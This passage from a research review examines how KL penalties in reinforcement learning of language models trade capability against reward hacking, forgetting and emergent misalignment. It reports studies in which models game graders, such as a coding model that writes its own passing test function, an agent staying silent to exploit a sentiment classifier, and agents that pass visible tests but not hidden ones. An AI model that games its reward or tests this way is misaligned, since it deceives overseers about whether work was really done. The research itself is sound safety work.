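A separate reason to drop the penalty is to save memory and computation, which has little to do with performance. The reference is normally as large as the policy, so for a 32-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter, it takes up about 64 gigabytes of memory. By the usual estimate, generating a token and learning from it takes about eight arithmetic operations per parameter, and scoring it with the reference adds two more. That is about a quarter more arithmetic at any model size, so wanting to save it does not imply that the penalty hurts large models more.

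The extra time may be proportionally smaller than the extra arithmetic, because writing answers one token at a time is slow. Han, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aligned Reward*, timed the first 200 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. Writing the answers took 33.0 of the 48.1 GPU-hours. They then added a reward that required one more pass through the model for every answer, much like the pass a KL penalty needs. Total time fell to 46.6 GPU-hours because the answers became shorter, and the phase that updates the model took almost exactly as long as before. Their method did not need a second model in memory, though, and holding one may be the more serious burden at larger sizes.

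### Training with and without the penalty

Han and colleagues also ran one of the more direct tests of removing the penalty. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on mathematics problems, with β at either 0.001 or zero, and tested it on five sets of problems. They tried each value of β with three rewards: one for correct answers only, one that added a bonus for brevity, and one that added their *self-aligned reward* instead. The self-aligned reward is higher when the question makes the answer much easier for the model to predict, and it favours short answers that stay close to the question.

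| Reward | Accuracy with penalty | Accuracy without | Average length with penalty (tokens) | Average length without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 53.37% | 53.97% | 763 | 779 |
| Correctness and brevity | 52.64% | 52.82% | 572 | 634 |
| Correctness and self-aligned reward | 54.13% | 53.31% | 602 | 560 |

With the correctness reward alone, removing the penalty raised average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. Most of the increase came from one set of school-level problems, where accuracy rose from 67.7% to 69.7%. On past AIME problems, the hardest set, accuracy fell from 13.9% to 13.6%. If the penalty were blocking solutions to hard problems that lie far from the reference model, one would expect removing it to help most on the hardest set. The 0.6-point difference has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the sampling of test questions alone, and differences between training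 runs would add to that.

Han and colleagues call the gaps relatively small and take them as a sign that training did not move the model far from its starting point. A large effect was unlikely with these settings. The answers averaged fewer than 800 tokens, so at β = 0.001 a drift of 0.01 nats per token would reduce the reward by less than 0.01 points. The result is useful evidence about a weak penalty in a short run, but it does not test the argument about long runs and long answers.

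With the self-aligned reward, removing the penalty instead lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. Han and colleagues think this reward, which does not measure correctness directly, had come to dominate training. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the self-aligned reward alone, its accuracy fell from 53.0% to 21.0% and its answers averaged only 84 tokens. The 0.8-point drop is small enough to be chance, but its direction is consistent with a penalty helping more when part of the reward is exploitable.

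Hong and colleagues found a larger effect in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. They trained it with GRPO on 20,000 problems and tested it on two sets of visual mathematics questions.

| | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 57.8% | 35.0% |
| With the penalty | 60.5% | 37.5% |
| Without the penalty | 64.1% | 38.9% |

On MathVista, the penalty reduced the model's gain from 6.3 points to 2.7. Almost all of this loss came from questions about statistics, where the model scored 78.1% without the penalty and 69.4% with it. Scores in the other three categories differed by less than a point. The starting model had scored 73.8% on the statistics questions, so the penalised model did worse than the reference it was meant to stay close to. A pull towards the reference does not easily explain a score below the reference's own, and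 some of the apparent loss may be due to chance in a single training run.

The model without the penalty learned faster at first, but its MathVista score later declined while the penalised model's score kept rising slowly. The model without the penalty also did worse on tests of general ability throughout training. Hong and colleagues attribute the decline to the policy forgetting knowledge that its reasoning depended on as it moved away from the reference model. In this experiment, then, the penalty appeared to hurt performance less as training continued, contrary to the argument that it hurts more.

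However, an unpenalised run that deteriorates is a poor estimate of the best achievable score, because another method might keep the early gains without the later damage. Hong and colleagues weakened the penalty only on correct answers to difficult prompts. When one answer in eight was correct, that answer received 29% of the usual penalty, and when half were correct, the correct ones received 74%. This version reached 66.1% on MathVista. The uniform penalty therefore lowered the score by at least 5.6 points relative to what the model could achieve, more than the comparison with no penalty suggested. The improvement also indicates that much of the shortfall came from difficult problems that the policy had just learned to solve, as expected from the distance argument.

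Experiments on larger models show no clear trend. Of the runs at 7 and 8 billion parameters described earlier, those by Yue and colleagues showed little effect on single-attempt accuracy, while those in *A Comedy of Estimators* showed a loss. The second set used penalty coefficients at least 50 times as large, so the difference is better explained by the strength of the penalty than by model size. *DAPO* used a much larger policy but reported no matching run with a penalty. NAVER does not give its model's size.

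### What a short experiment can miss

A penalty can slow learning or lower the level at which learning stops, and the two are easy to confuse in short experiments. In the made-up example below, a model without a penalty would eventually gain 30 points, approaching that limit exponentially with a time constant of 1,000 steps. One penalty increases the time constant to 1,500 steps without changing the limit, while the other lowers the limit to 25 points without changing the time constant.

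| | Gain after 500 steps | Gain after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 11.8 | 29.8 |
| Penalty that slows learning | 8.5 | 28.9 |
| Penalty that lowers the limit | 9.8 | 24.8 |

After 500 steps, the penalty that slows learning looks worse, with a loss of 3.3 points compared with 2.0 for the other penalty. After 5,000 steps, its loss has shrunk to 0.9 points, while the other penalty's loss has grown to 5.0. A developer who chose between them after 500 steps would pick the one with the larger loss after 5,000.

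The experiments disagree about whether the penalty lowers the performance a model can reach or only slows its improvement. The penalised models in *Online Refiner* stopped improving, which suggests the former. The penalised model that Hong and colleagues trained was slower but still improving. For right-or-wrong rewards and a small β, the formula for the best policy supports the view that the penalty only slows improvement, as long as the reference model solves each problem at least occasionally. If the prompts keep getting harder, the penalty can still end up limiting performance.

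Larger models also tend to get more reinforcement learning and to write longer answers, so a penalty could hurt them more even if size itself made no difference. To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare sizes at the same number of steps and the same limit on answer length, then repeat the comparison with runs several times as long. If the gap between penalised and unpenalised models widened by the same amount at every size, the cause would be the length of training. Some developers removed the penalty in RLVR because they thought it was not worth having when a program checked the answers. But a higher mathematics score does not show what else the model lost or learned to exploit, so researchers would also need to measure safety.

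## What a given distance still prevents in more capable models

A fair comparison of how much performance models of different sizes lose to regularisation must hold safety fixed. It therefore depends on how much reward hacking a given KL limit prevents, as well as how much improvement it allows. If a limit of one nat permits more hacking in a capable model than in a weak one, developers will have to keep the capable model closer to its reference. The capable model could then lose more performance, even though it needs to move less to do its job well.

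### How little KL a familiar hack needs

The minimum-KL formula for correct answers also applies to hacks. The table shows its results for hacks that the reference model produces with different probabilities.

| Hacking rate of the reference | Least KL for 10% hacking | Least KL for 50% hacking | Highest hacking rate at 1 nat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1.06 nats | 6.21 nats | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.37 nats | 2.76 nats | 22% |
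| 1% | 0.14 nats | 1.61 nats | 36% |
| 5% | 0.02 nats | 0.83 nats | 56% |

Raising a hack from 0.1% of answers to half takes a KL divergence of about 2.8 nats, while raising one from 5% to half takes 0.83. For rare hacks, each tenfold rise in the starting probability reduces the required divergence by about 1.15 nats. A limit on KL divergence is even weaker protection against occasional hacking, since one nat is enough to raise a one-in-a-million hack to nearly 10% of answers.

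A fixed penalty, like a fixed budget, prevents less hacking when the reference model already hacks more often. Suppose a hack earns one point more reward than the other answers, which all earn the same. To hold the optimal policy at 10% hacking, developers need a penalty coefficient β of 0.21 if the reference model hacks 0.1% of the time, and 1.34, about six times as much, if it hacks 5% of the time.

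This can cancel the advantage of a better starting model. In the next table, developers choose the largest KL budget that rules out every policy with more than 10% hacking. The last column gives the highest success rate a policy could reach within that budget.

| Starting model | Correct answers | Hacks | Safe KL budget | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 0.1% | 0.37 nats | 72% |
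| Large, hack equally rare | 60% | 0.1% | 0.37 nats | 96% |
| Large, hack more common | 60% | 5% | 0.02 nats | 70% |

The large model still outperforms the small one if the hack is equally rare in both, and the constraint reduces its performance only a little. But if the large model already hacks 5% of the time, the distance it can safely move from the reference model is so small that it ends up performing slightly worse than the small one.

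A budget chosen this way guards against the worst policy it allows, though training may never find that policy. When a hack and a correct solution earn the same reward, the ideal penalised policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model. Hacks then make up 0.3% of the rewarded answers for the small model and 0.2% or 7.7% for the large one. If a learned reward scores a hack higher than an honest answer, as happened with the padded summary in the earlier example, the hack's share grows as β falls.

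### Why a model of human behaviour leaves room for inhuman behaviour

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that keeping a policy close to a pretrained language model does not ensure that it behaves much like a person, even though the model learned to predict text that people wrote. They argue that this failure is clearest for advanced agents.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose the people in the training data never take a certain action, but the model gives it a probability of 1% because it has seen only a finite record. The divergence of the people from the model is just 0.01 nats, so the model is an excellent predictor by the usual standard of training. But a policy that matches the model, taking the action 1% of the time, has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the people.

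A careful predictor has to give such actions some probability, because in an unfamiliar situation past data can't show for certain what people would do. Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised predictor called Solomonoff induction. It assigns a weight to every hypothesis a computer program can express, with more weight on shorter programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

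For any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave, a second program can match its predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on do whatever earns nearly the maximum reward. Past evidence cannot favour either program, because both have predicted all the data equally well. Until that event, they differ only in length, because the second program needs extra code to describe the reward, the triggering event and the target level of reward, plus a small fixed amount to search through possible policies.

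If the extra code took 10 bits, the reward-seeking version would keep at least 1/1,024 of the original's weight, so an agent could switch to that behaviour with a KL divergence of at most about 6.9 nats. The actual number of bits depends on the reward and the event, and the bound is lowest when the event is simple to describe. The bound does not depend on how well the people behaved or how long the agent keeps acting.

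More training data helps only a little. As the data grows, the simplest event that has yet to occur in it becomes more complex, which raises the KL divergence required for the switch. Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare the problem to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. By this argument, developers who train a reference model on much more data should not expect to relax the KL budget by much.

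Most of the KL divergence also comes from the agent's initial switch to a simple behaviour. After the switch, the predictor conditions on the recent history and gives a high probability to more of the same, so continuing the behaviour adds almost nothing to the divergence.

Cohen and colleagues looked for this pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student and was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies, as scored by a small classifier. The untrained Mixtral model wrote the student's lines and served as the reference for the teacher. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, over which the agent had a fixed total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

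The agent, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing, because an empty message tended to produce an empty reply, which the classifier scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. With 20 nats, the agent used much of its budget on the first few silent turns, and staying silent after that needed little more of it. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used nearly its whole budget trying to stay silent and had moderate success.

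GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and rated the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent's in 89%. Neither budget prevented the hack. A 10-nat budget corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations contains a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks like the student's. The agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from the behaviour of real teachers, even though it stayed within 10 nats of the model that imitates them.

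The researchers used a hard budget because, at least in this task, they could not find a penalty coefficient β that blocked the hack and still left room for improvement. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised β enough to prevent that, the agent never learned anything useful.

In longer conversations with the same total KL budget, silent turns were about as frequent as before at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total KL divergence instead of KL per token. A limit of 0.01 nats per token would allow 200 nats over a 20,000-token answer, ten times the total that was enough to silence the teacher. But a limit on the total also restricts honest improvements that need many separate changes over a long answer, as the previous section explained. A simple persistent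 hack uses KL mainly for its first change, so maintaining the same level of safety could mean giving up more honest improvement as answers get longer.

The theory and the experiment support each other only in part. Solomonoff induction is an idealisation that no real system can run, and Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian predictor. The theorem concerns behaviour that is simple because it maximises reward, whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. The experiment also used only one reference model, so it can't show whether larger models can make the switch with less divergence from the reference model. Cohen and colleagues think today's systems are too weak to show the predicted failure in full.

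### Rare answers with very large errors

A KL constraint can also fail because of errors in the reward. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and examine how the size of the rarest errors affects what the constraint can prevent.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. When the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference. It does this by producing, a tiny fraction of the time, an answer that the proxy enormously overrates.

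For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for every t above 1. A policy raises that probability to 1/t and otherwise copies the reference. The last column shows the most any policy could gain at the same KL divergence if the errors were normally distributed with the same standard deviation.

| Errors the policy seeks | Probability under reference | Probability under policy | KL (nats) | Rise in average proxy reward | Most possible with normal errors |
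|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 1.3 | 0.74 |
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 0.082 | 1.5 | 0.35 |
| Above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 0.013 | 1.5 | 0.14 |

The KL divergence shrinks towards zero down the table, while the gain in proxy reward stays about the same. In the bottom row, the policy differs from the reference on about one answer in a thousand, so the average true reward hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A tighter KL budget can't prevent it, because such policies exist within any budget above zero.

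If the error is instead light-tailed, and the true reward is also light-tailed, independent of the error and without an upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward rises without limit as developers lower β. The proxy therefore remains useful however hard the policy optimises it.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a Pythia-based model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, which has 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences that a Llama chat model wrote. The scores for the Llama text looked roughly normal, with no sign of heavy tails. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, but random tokens are a less realistic starting point for training.

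They also searched for extreme cases with a method that other researchers use to find inputs that break safety training. The best sequence they found was so unlikely under the Llama model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the reference. That policy's average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, far less than a policy could gain at the same distance by selecting good ordinary answers. The search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme ones.

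A light-tailed proxy can still be unsafe, because its errors may depend on the quality of the answer. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that is noisy on answers of middling quality and exact on all others, with errors that average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores then go to middling answers that happened to get large positive errors, so selecting harder for proxy reward stops improving true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation even though reward models appear to be light-tailed.

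The theorem shows that harmful policies exist close to the reference, but training might not find them. It doesn't apply to rewards with an upper limit, such as one point for a correct answer, and matters more for open-ended rewards such as trading profits, which are naturally heavy-tailed. Clipping those profits would remove the extreme values, but it would also teach a trading agent to ignore huge gains and losses. If developers give more capable models more jobs with such rewards, a KL constraint may protect less than it did in chat training. The change would come from the reward, not the model's size.

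### Whether more capable models hack more

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an influential early study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that more capable agents often exploit flawed rewards more than less capable ones do. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards across four simulated settings (traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game). Depending on the setting, they varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

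For five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as agents became more capable, and in four of those cases it dropped suddenly at a certain size. In one traffic task, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small models learned to merge a car onto the motorway with little disruption. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, which left its driver stuck but kept the many cars on the motorway moving quickly.

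More capability was sometimes harmless. One version of the Atari game rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger agents mostly did this by flying better, which also raised their true score. Pan and colleagues studied control policies in simulators rather than language models, which start with broad knowledge of human behaviour. Still, the sudden drops are a reason for caution when tuning a penalty on a small model, because the hack it needs to prevent may appear only in a larger one.

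*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar threshold in language models trained on coding tasks with a flawed grader. A 1.5-billion-parameter model ended training with a hacking rate of only 8%. It scored 0.10 on a probe of whether a model has learned what the grader will accept, compared with 0.60 to 0.82 for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. In this environment, frequent hacking appeared only in models that had also learned to predict what the grader would accept.

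Other experiments suggest the opposite. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models of four sizes to answer questions about images and to refuse dangerous requests. They compared three automatic rewards. The first mostly scored whether the model refused, the second added a comparison with a reference answer, and the third also rewarded words that matched objects in the image. A much larger model judged whether each answer was a hack, such as a needless refusal.

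| Policy size | Refusal reward | With reference answer | With image keywords too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Hacking fell as models got larger under every reward, but it did not disappear. With the refusal reward, the judge still rated 54.9% of the largest model's answers worse than the answers that model gave before reinforcement learning. Improving the reward also reduced hacking about as much as a large increase in size did. A 4-billion-parameter model with the reference-answer reward hacked less than a 32-billion-parameter model with the refusal reward.

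These runs included a KL penalty with β = 0.04 at every size, which was weak compared with the reward. At the ideal optimum, an advantage of one point in GRPO's normalised reward would multiply a hack's odds by e²⁵, or about 72 billion. Yao and colleagues did not train models without the penalty or report how far each model moved. The larger models may have hacked less because they moved less, because they started from better behaviour, or because they could find honest answers more easily. The experiment therefore can't show whether a nat of KL divergence prevented more hacking at larger sizes.

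The downward trend also depended on the training algorithm. In a separate test, the researchers gave five points for one exact refusal phrase and deducted one point for most other answers. As models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, hacking fell from 67.2% to 45.5% with DAPO, but stayed between 48% and 53% with GRPO and between 67% and 68% with RLOO.

Tests of finished models give some idea of how often a future reference model might produce a hack. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents long programming tasks and compares their scores on visible and hidden tests. Nearly all the agents did well on the visible tests, and stronger models had smaller gaps between the two scores, though even the strongest had one. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models hacked less, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 hacked more often on ambiguous problems.

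The decline may partly reflect the choice of tasks. *EvilGenie* leaves open whether hacking has moved to harder problems instead of becoming less common, and *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives some support to the idea that it has. It tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in text-based games. Most hacked more as the games became harder. Telling the models to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When models kept a memory from one game to the next, those that had started hacking tended to continue, which resembles the one-off switch that Cohen and colleagues describe.

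A model can also hack a reward before any training on the task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) revisits small test environments in which the visible reward leaves out a safety goal. Without task-specific training, frontier models scored well on the visible reward and poorly on the hidden goal, and training them on the visible reward could widen the gap. The lower rows of the first table in this section apply to hacks like these, and a small KL budget gives little protection against them.

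### When the penalty stops hacking and learning together

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, describe a penalty that prevented a hack but had a clear drawback. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems whose grader had a loophole. The model could write its own test function, and if that function ran without an error, the answer earned the same maximum reward as a correct solution. They then tested the model on 150 other problems, using the training prompt and three alternatives, including one with an instruction not to hack.

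| | Accuracy, training prompt | Hacking, training prompt | Accuracy, prompt against hacking | Hacking, prompt against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.0% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 45.4% | 49.8% | 44.0% | 53.6% |
| GRPO, KL penalty | 40.7% | 0.0% | 39.6% | 0.0% |

Without a penalty, the model learned to hack on about half of the problems, even when the prompt forbade it. With a KL penalty of weight 0.05, it did not hack under any of the four prompts, but its accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the penalty stopped the hacking largely by limiting how much the model changed, which prevented useful change as well.

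The unpenalised run hacked too often to be a good baseline for measuring how much the penalty reduced accuracy. A better baseline is a method from the same experiment that penalises changes in the model's behaviour under its default prompt. It reached 44.2% accuracy under the training prompt, with a hacking rate of 0.2%. By this comparison, the ordinary KL penalty prevented about 3.5 points of a possible gain of about 6, at nearly the same level of safety. This estimate is rough because scores varied by several points between runs of the same method.

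The formula for the best penalised policy predicts a much smaller loss at this weight. The gap probably arose because real training is inefficient, as discussed earlier, or because 200 updates were too few for a penalised model to improve. The researchers tested the ordinary penalty on only one model size, so the result can't show whether a larger model would lose more or less.

### Whether a better reference is a safer one

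The main reply to these worries is that a better reference model should be safer to stay close to. Its probability is concentrated on good answers, so there should be fewer hacks within the same distance for training to amplify. Gao and colleagues' suggestion that larger models describe human demonstrators more accurately supports this view, as do the falling rates that Yao and colleagues measured.

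This reply can be made exact for rewards that score hacks and correct solutions equally, because the ideal policy then keeps the reference model's ratio of hacks to correct solutions. Suppose a new model raises the success rate on a task from 30% to 60% while hacks stay at 1%. Hacks then fall from 3.2% to 1.6% of the ideal policy's rewarded answers. The new model needs to move less from its reference and is also safer after the same training, and both reduce its regularisation cost.

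The reply is weakest for problems that the new model rarely solves. By the same calculation, if it solves a problem only 1% of the time and hacks it 1% of the time, half of the rewarded answers are hacks. Training concentrates on such problems if developers choose tasks at the limit of a model's ability, and several current models hack most on these tasks. A better reference should therefore lower the cost of doing a familiar job safely, but it may not lower the cost of training on the hardest new tasks.

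A low measured hacking rate may also understate the risk of hacking. Zhao and colleagues' untrained model did not hack on any of 150 test problems, but its true rate could still be as high as 2%, and raising the rate from 2% to half of all answers takes only 1.3 nats. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions on its probe of grader knowledge in all three model families it compared, even though safety behaviour could partly stop them from acting on that knowledge.

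Even a real improvement in the reference model adds only a little to the distance needed for a hack to become common. If a rare hack becomes ten times rarer in the reference, the trained model must move about 1.15 nats further before the hack reaches half of all answers. If the reference is safer because it resembles people more closely, it may also limit capability. Cohen and colleagues warn that a KL constraint designed to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit how far a system can exceed human ability.

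Rarity also protects against hacks in a way the KL formulas don't capture, because a policy can't learn from a hack it never samples. A run with 200 updates, each using 16 answers to each of 16 prompts, produces about 51,000 answers. In that many answers from the reference, a hack with a starting probability of 5% would appear more than 2,500 times, while a one-in-a-million hack would probably not appear at all. In a run a hundred times as long, the rare hack would appear about five times on average, so longer training can expose a loophole that never appeared in a shorter run with the same reference and penalty.

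## Keeping earlier safety training and general abilities

Besides guarding against reward hacking, the KL penalty is supposed to preserve what a model learned in earlier training, including its refusals. The penalty limits change only on the training prompts, so the cost of this protection depends on how well staying close to the reference model on those prompts keeps the model close on others. The cost also depends on whether larger models need less protection.

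### Why distance on a new task predicts forgetting

Staying close to the reference model seems to preserve earlier abilities fairly well. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. They trained some models by reinforcement learning, with a reward for success and no KL penalty, and others by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce fixed example answers. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, covering areas such as general knowledge, common sense and programming, and the robot models on opening and closing drawers. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier ability, while the SFT models lost much of theirs.

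To look for the cause, they repeated the experiment on a network small enough to train about 500 times per method. The network first learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, by naming any digit of the same parity, and to recognise clothing. The researchers then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A quadratic curve based on the KL divergence on the digit task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it. In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71%.

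Two equally accurate networks can be at very different distances from their starting point. Suppose that when the starting network is shown a 4, it spreads 90% of its probability evenly over the five even digits. A network that keeps those proportions and drops the odd digits is 0.11 nats away, while one that answers "0" for every even digit is 1.71 nats away. Training on an SFT dataset that labels every even digit 0 moves the network towards the second solution. Reinforcement learning samples the network's own answers and rewards every correct one, so it doesn't favour that solution.

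Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the policy closest to its starting point among those that are always correct. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, and training can end up far from that policy. Dymetman's toy model, for example, collapsed onto repetitive answers.

Two further tests suggest that the distance matters more than the training method. When the researchers trained the small network by SFT on labels drawn from the closest perfectly accurate distribution, it forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning, so here too reinforcement learning had moved the network further than necessary. SFT on the answers of a network already trained by reinforcement learning gave about the same trade-off as reinforcement learning itself.

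The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the divergence in the usual penalty. This version grows quickly when the policy stops doing things the reference often did. The usual version, KL(π‖π_ref), explained 93% of the variation, so the direction made little difference in the toy network.

No one has fully explained the link yet. A natural guess is that, because all tasks share the same weights, an update that strongly changes the answers to one task disturbs the others. In the toy network, the updates that caused the largest KL changes did tend to point in the direction that most damaged clothing recognition.

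If the link holds at larger sizes, a stronger starting model should forget less, because it has to move less to reach a given success rate. The only comparison of sizes in *RL's Razor* doesn't show this. After SFT on the chemistry questions, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all reached high accuracy only by losing substantial general ability, although the larger ones started with more of it. But SFT pulls a model towards whatever answers the dataset contains, so a larger model may not benefit from being close to a good solution. The researchers didn't repeat the comparison with reinforcement learning, and they say the behaviour of the largest models is unknown.

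### Refusals after training on mathematics and code

None of those tests measured whether the models still refused dangerous requests. An Amazon study by Cho, Song and colleagues, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, examines this for RLVR. Its theory starts from the ideal penalised policy, which multiplies the probability of each line of reasoning by w = exp(g/β), where g is its chance of success. If s is the chance that the resulting answer is safe, average safety changes by

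$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

If safety and success are independent under the reference model, their covariance is zero and training leaves safety unchanged. If they are related, safety changes by at most the square root of the chi-squared divergence between the trained policy and the reference. Chi-squared divergence is another measure of the distance between distributions.

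This worst-case limit is loose. For right-or-wrong rewards and a very small β, the chi-squared divergence approaches 1/p − 1, where p is the reference model's success rate. A model that starts at 90% could lose up to 33 percentage points of safety, and one that starts at 60% could lose up to 82. At 50% or below, the limit allows any loss. Like the minimum KL, the limit shrinks as the starting model improves on a fixed task.

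The theory also compares success and safety on the same prompt, so it can't predict how training on mathematics changes the answers to harmful requests, an effect that only an experiment can measure.

Cho and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 models on 1,418 harmful requests from five sets and used a classifier to judge the answers. Averaged over all comparisons, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful answers by 3.2 percentage points and SFT raised it by 24.8. However, the RLVR average includes a specialised mathematics model that gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the largest set before training, and to 52.6% or 38.0% afterwards, depending on the version. Models with earlier instruction training are a better test of whether RLVR preserves refusals. The table gives every prompt equal weight.

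| Instruction-trained model | Harmful answers | Score on competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 14.5% | 77.2% |
| 7B, after RLVR | 16.9% | 76.2% |
| 32B, before | 9.8% | 81.6% |
| 32B, after RLVR | 13.8% | 82.2% |
| 32B, after SFT (OpenThinker) | 25.0% | 93.2% |
| 32B, after SFT (s1.1) | 44.1% | 91.6% |

Harmful answers rose slightly at 7 billion parameters and somewhat more at 32 billion. The larger model's increase came entirely from one set of 1,000 requests, where its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Cho and colleagues conclude that model size has only a marginal effect. That is reasonable for their average harmfulness scores, but the results don't show that RLVR left the larger model's refusals intact.

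The penalty coefficient β also differed between sizes, but the larger model lost more safety despite its higher value (0.001, versus 0.0001 for the smaller model). Without runs at β = 0, we can't tell whether the penalty prevented a larger loss or had almost no effect. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting with no penalty, so learning from the model's own answers may provide most of the protection.

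The contrast with SFT is less impressive than it looks, because the RLVR models in the table barely changed in mathematics scores, while the SFT models gained 10 points or more. A fair comparison would require models with similar gains, as in *RL's Razor*.

### KL terms against emergent misalignment

Nothing about training on mathematics should make a model harmful, but training on other data can. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with hidden security flaws, makes a model give harmful answers about unrelated subjects. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL term could prevent it. Their main experiments used SFT and penalized divergence from the original model on the training examples, with a weight of 0.1.

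The experiments trained Qwen2.5 models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets of subtly harmful code and advice. A good defence would let the model learn the narrow behaviour while keeping its other answers safe. The results are averages over the four datasets, with one run for each model and dataset.

| Model | KL term | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers in the trained subject |
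|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | No | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 7B | Yes | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| 32B | No | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| 32B | Yes | 2.8% | 18.7% |

The KL term removed more than 90% of the general misalignment at both sizes. It also suppressed much of what the models were supposed to learn, leaving 54% of the narrow behaviour in the smaller model and 42% in the larger one. The larger model remained slightly less safe, and reducing its misalignment to 1.6% would require a stronger penalty, which would probably suppress more of the narrow behaviour. This is some of the most direct evidence that the penalty can suppress more learning in larger models at nearly equal safety. The evidence is thin because it comes from only two sizes and from SFT rather than reinforcement learning. The behaviour to be learned was also harmful, so a penalty that discourages harmful answers in general might suppress it more than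 it would suppress useful learning.

Another defence in the same study gives a rough ceiling on how much of the narrow behaviour the smaller model can keep at a similar level of safety. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% of ordinary helpful answers into the training data, choosing answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned much lower probability than the aligned model did. General misalignment fell to 1.0%, and the narrow behaviour stayed at 36.3%, about 17 points higher than under the KL term. However, 13.4% of the model's answers to general questions were incoherent with the mixture, compared with 1.3% under the KL term. For the larger model, the mixture left general misalignment at 4.5%, higher than under the KL term, so it doesn't provide a ceiling there.

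On harmless tasks, the effect of the KL term depended heavily on what the model had to learn. The researchers invented an algebra exercise in which the arithmetic symbols swap meanings. Ordinary SFT reached 30% to 38% on these problems, while the model with the KL term stayed at 0% or 1%, the same as before training. But on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the KL term raised the score from 41.6% to 44.6%.

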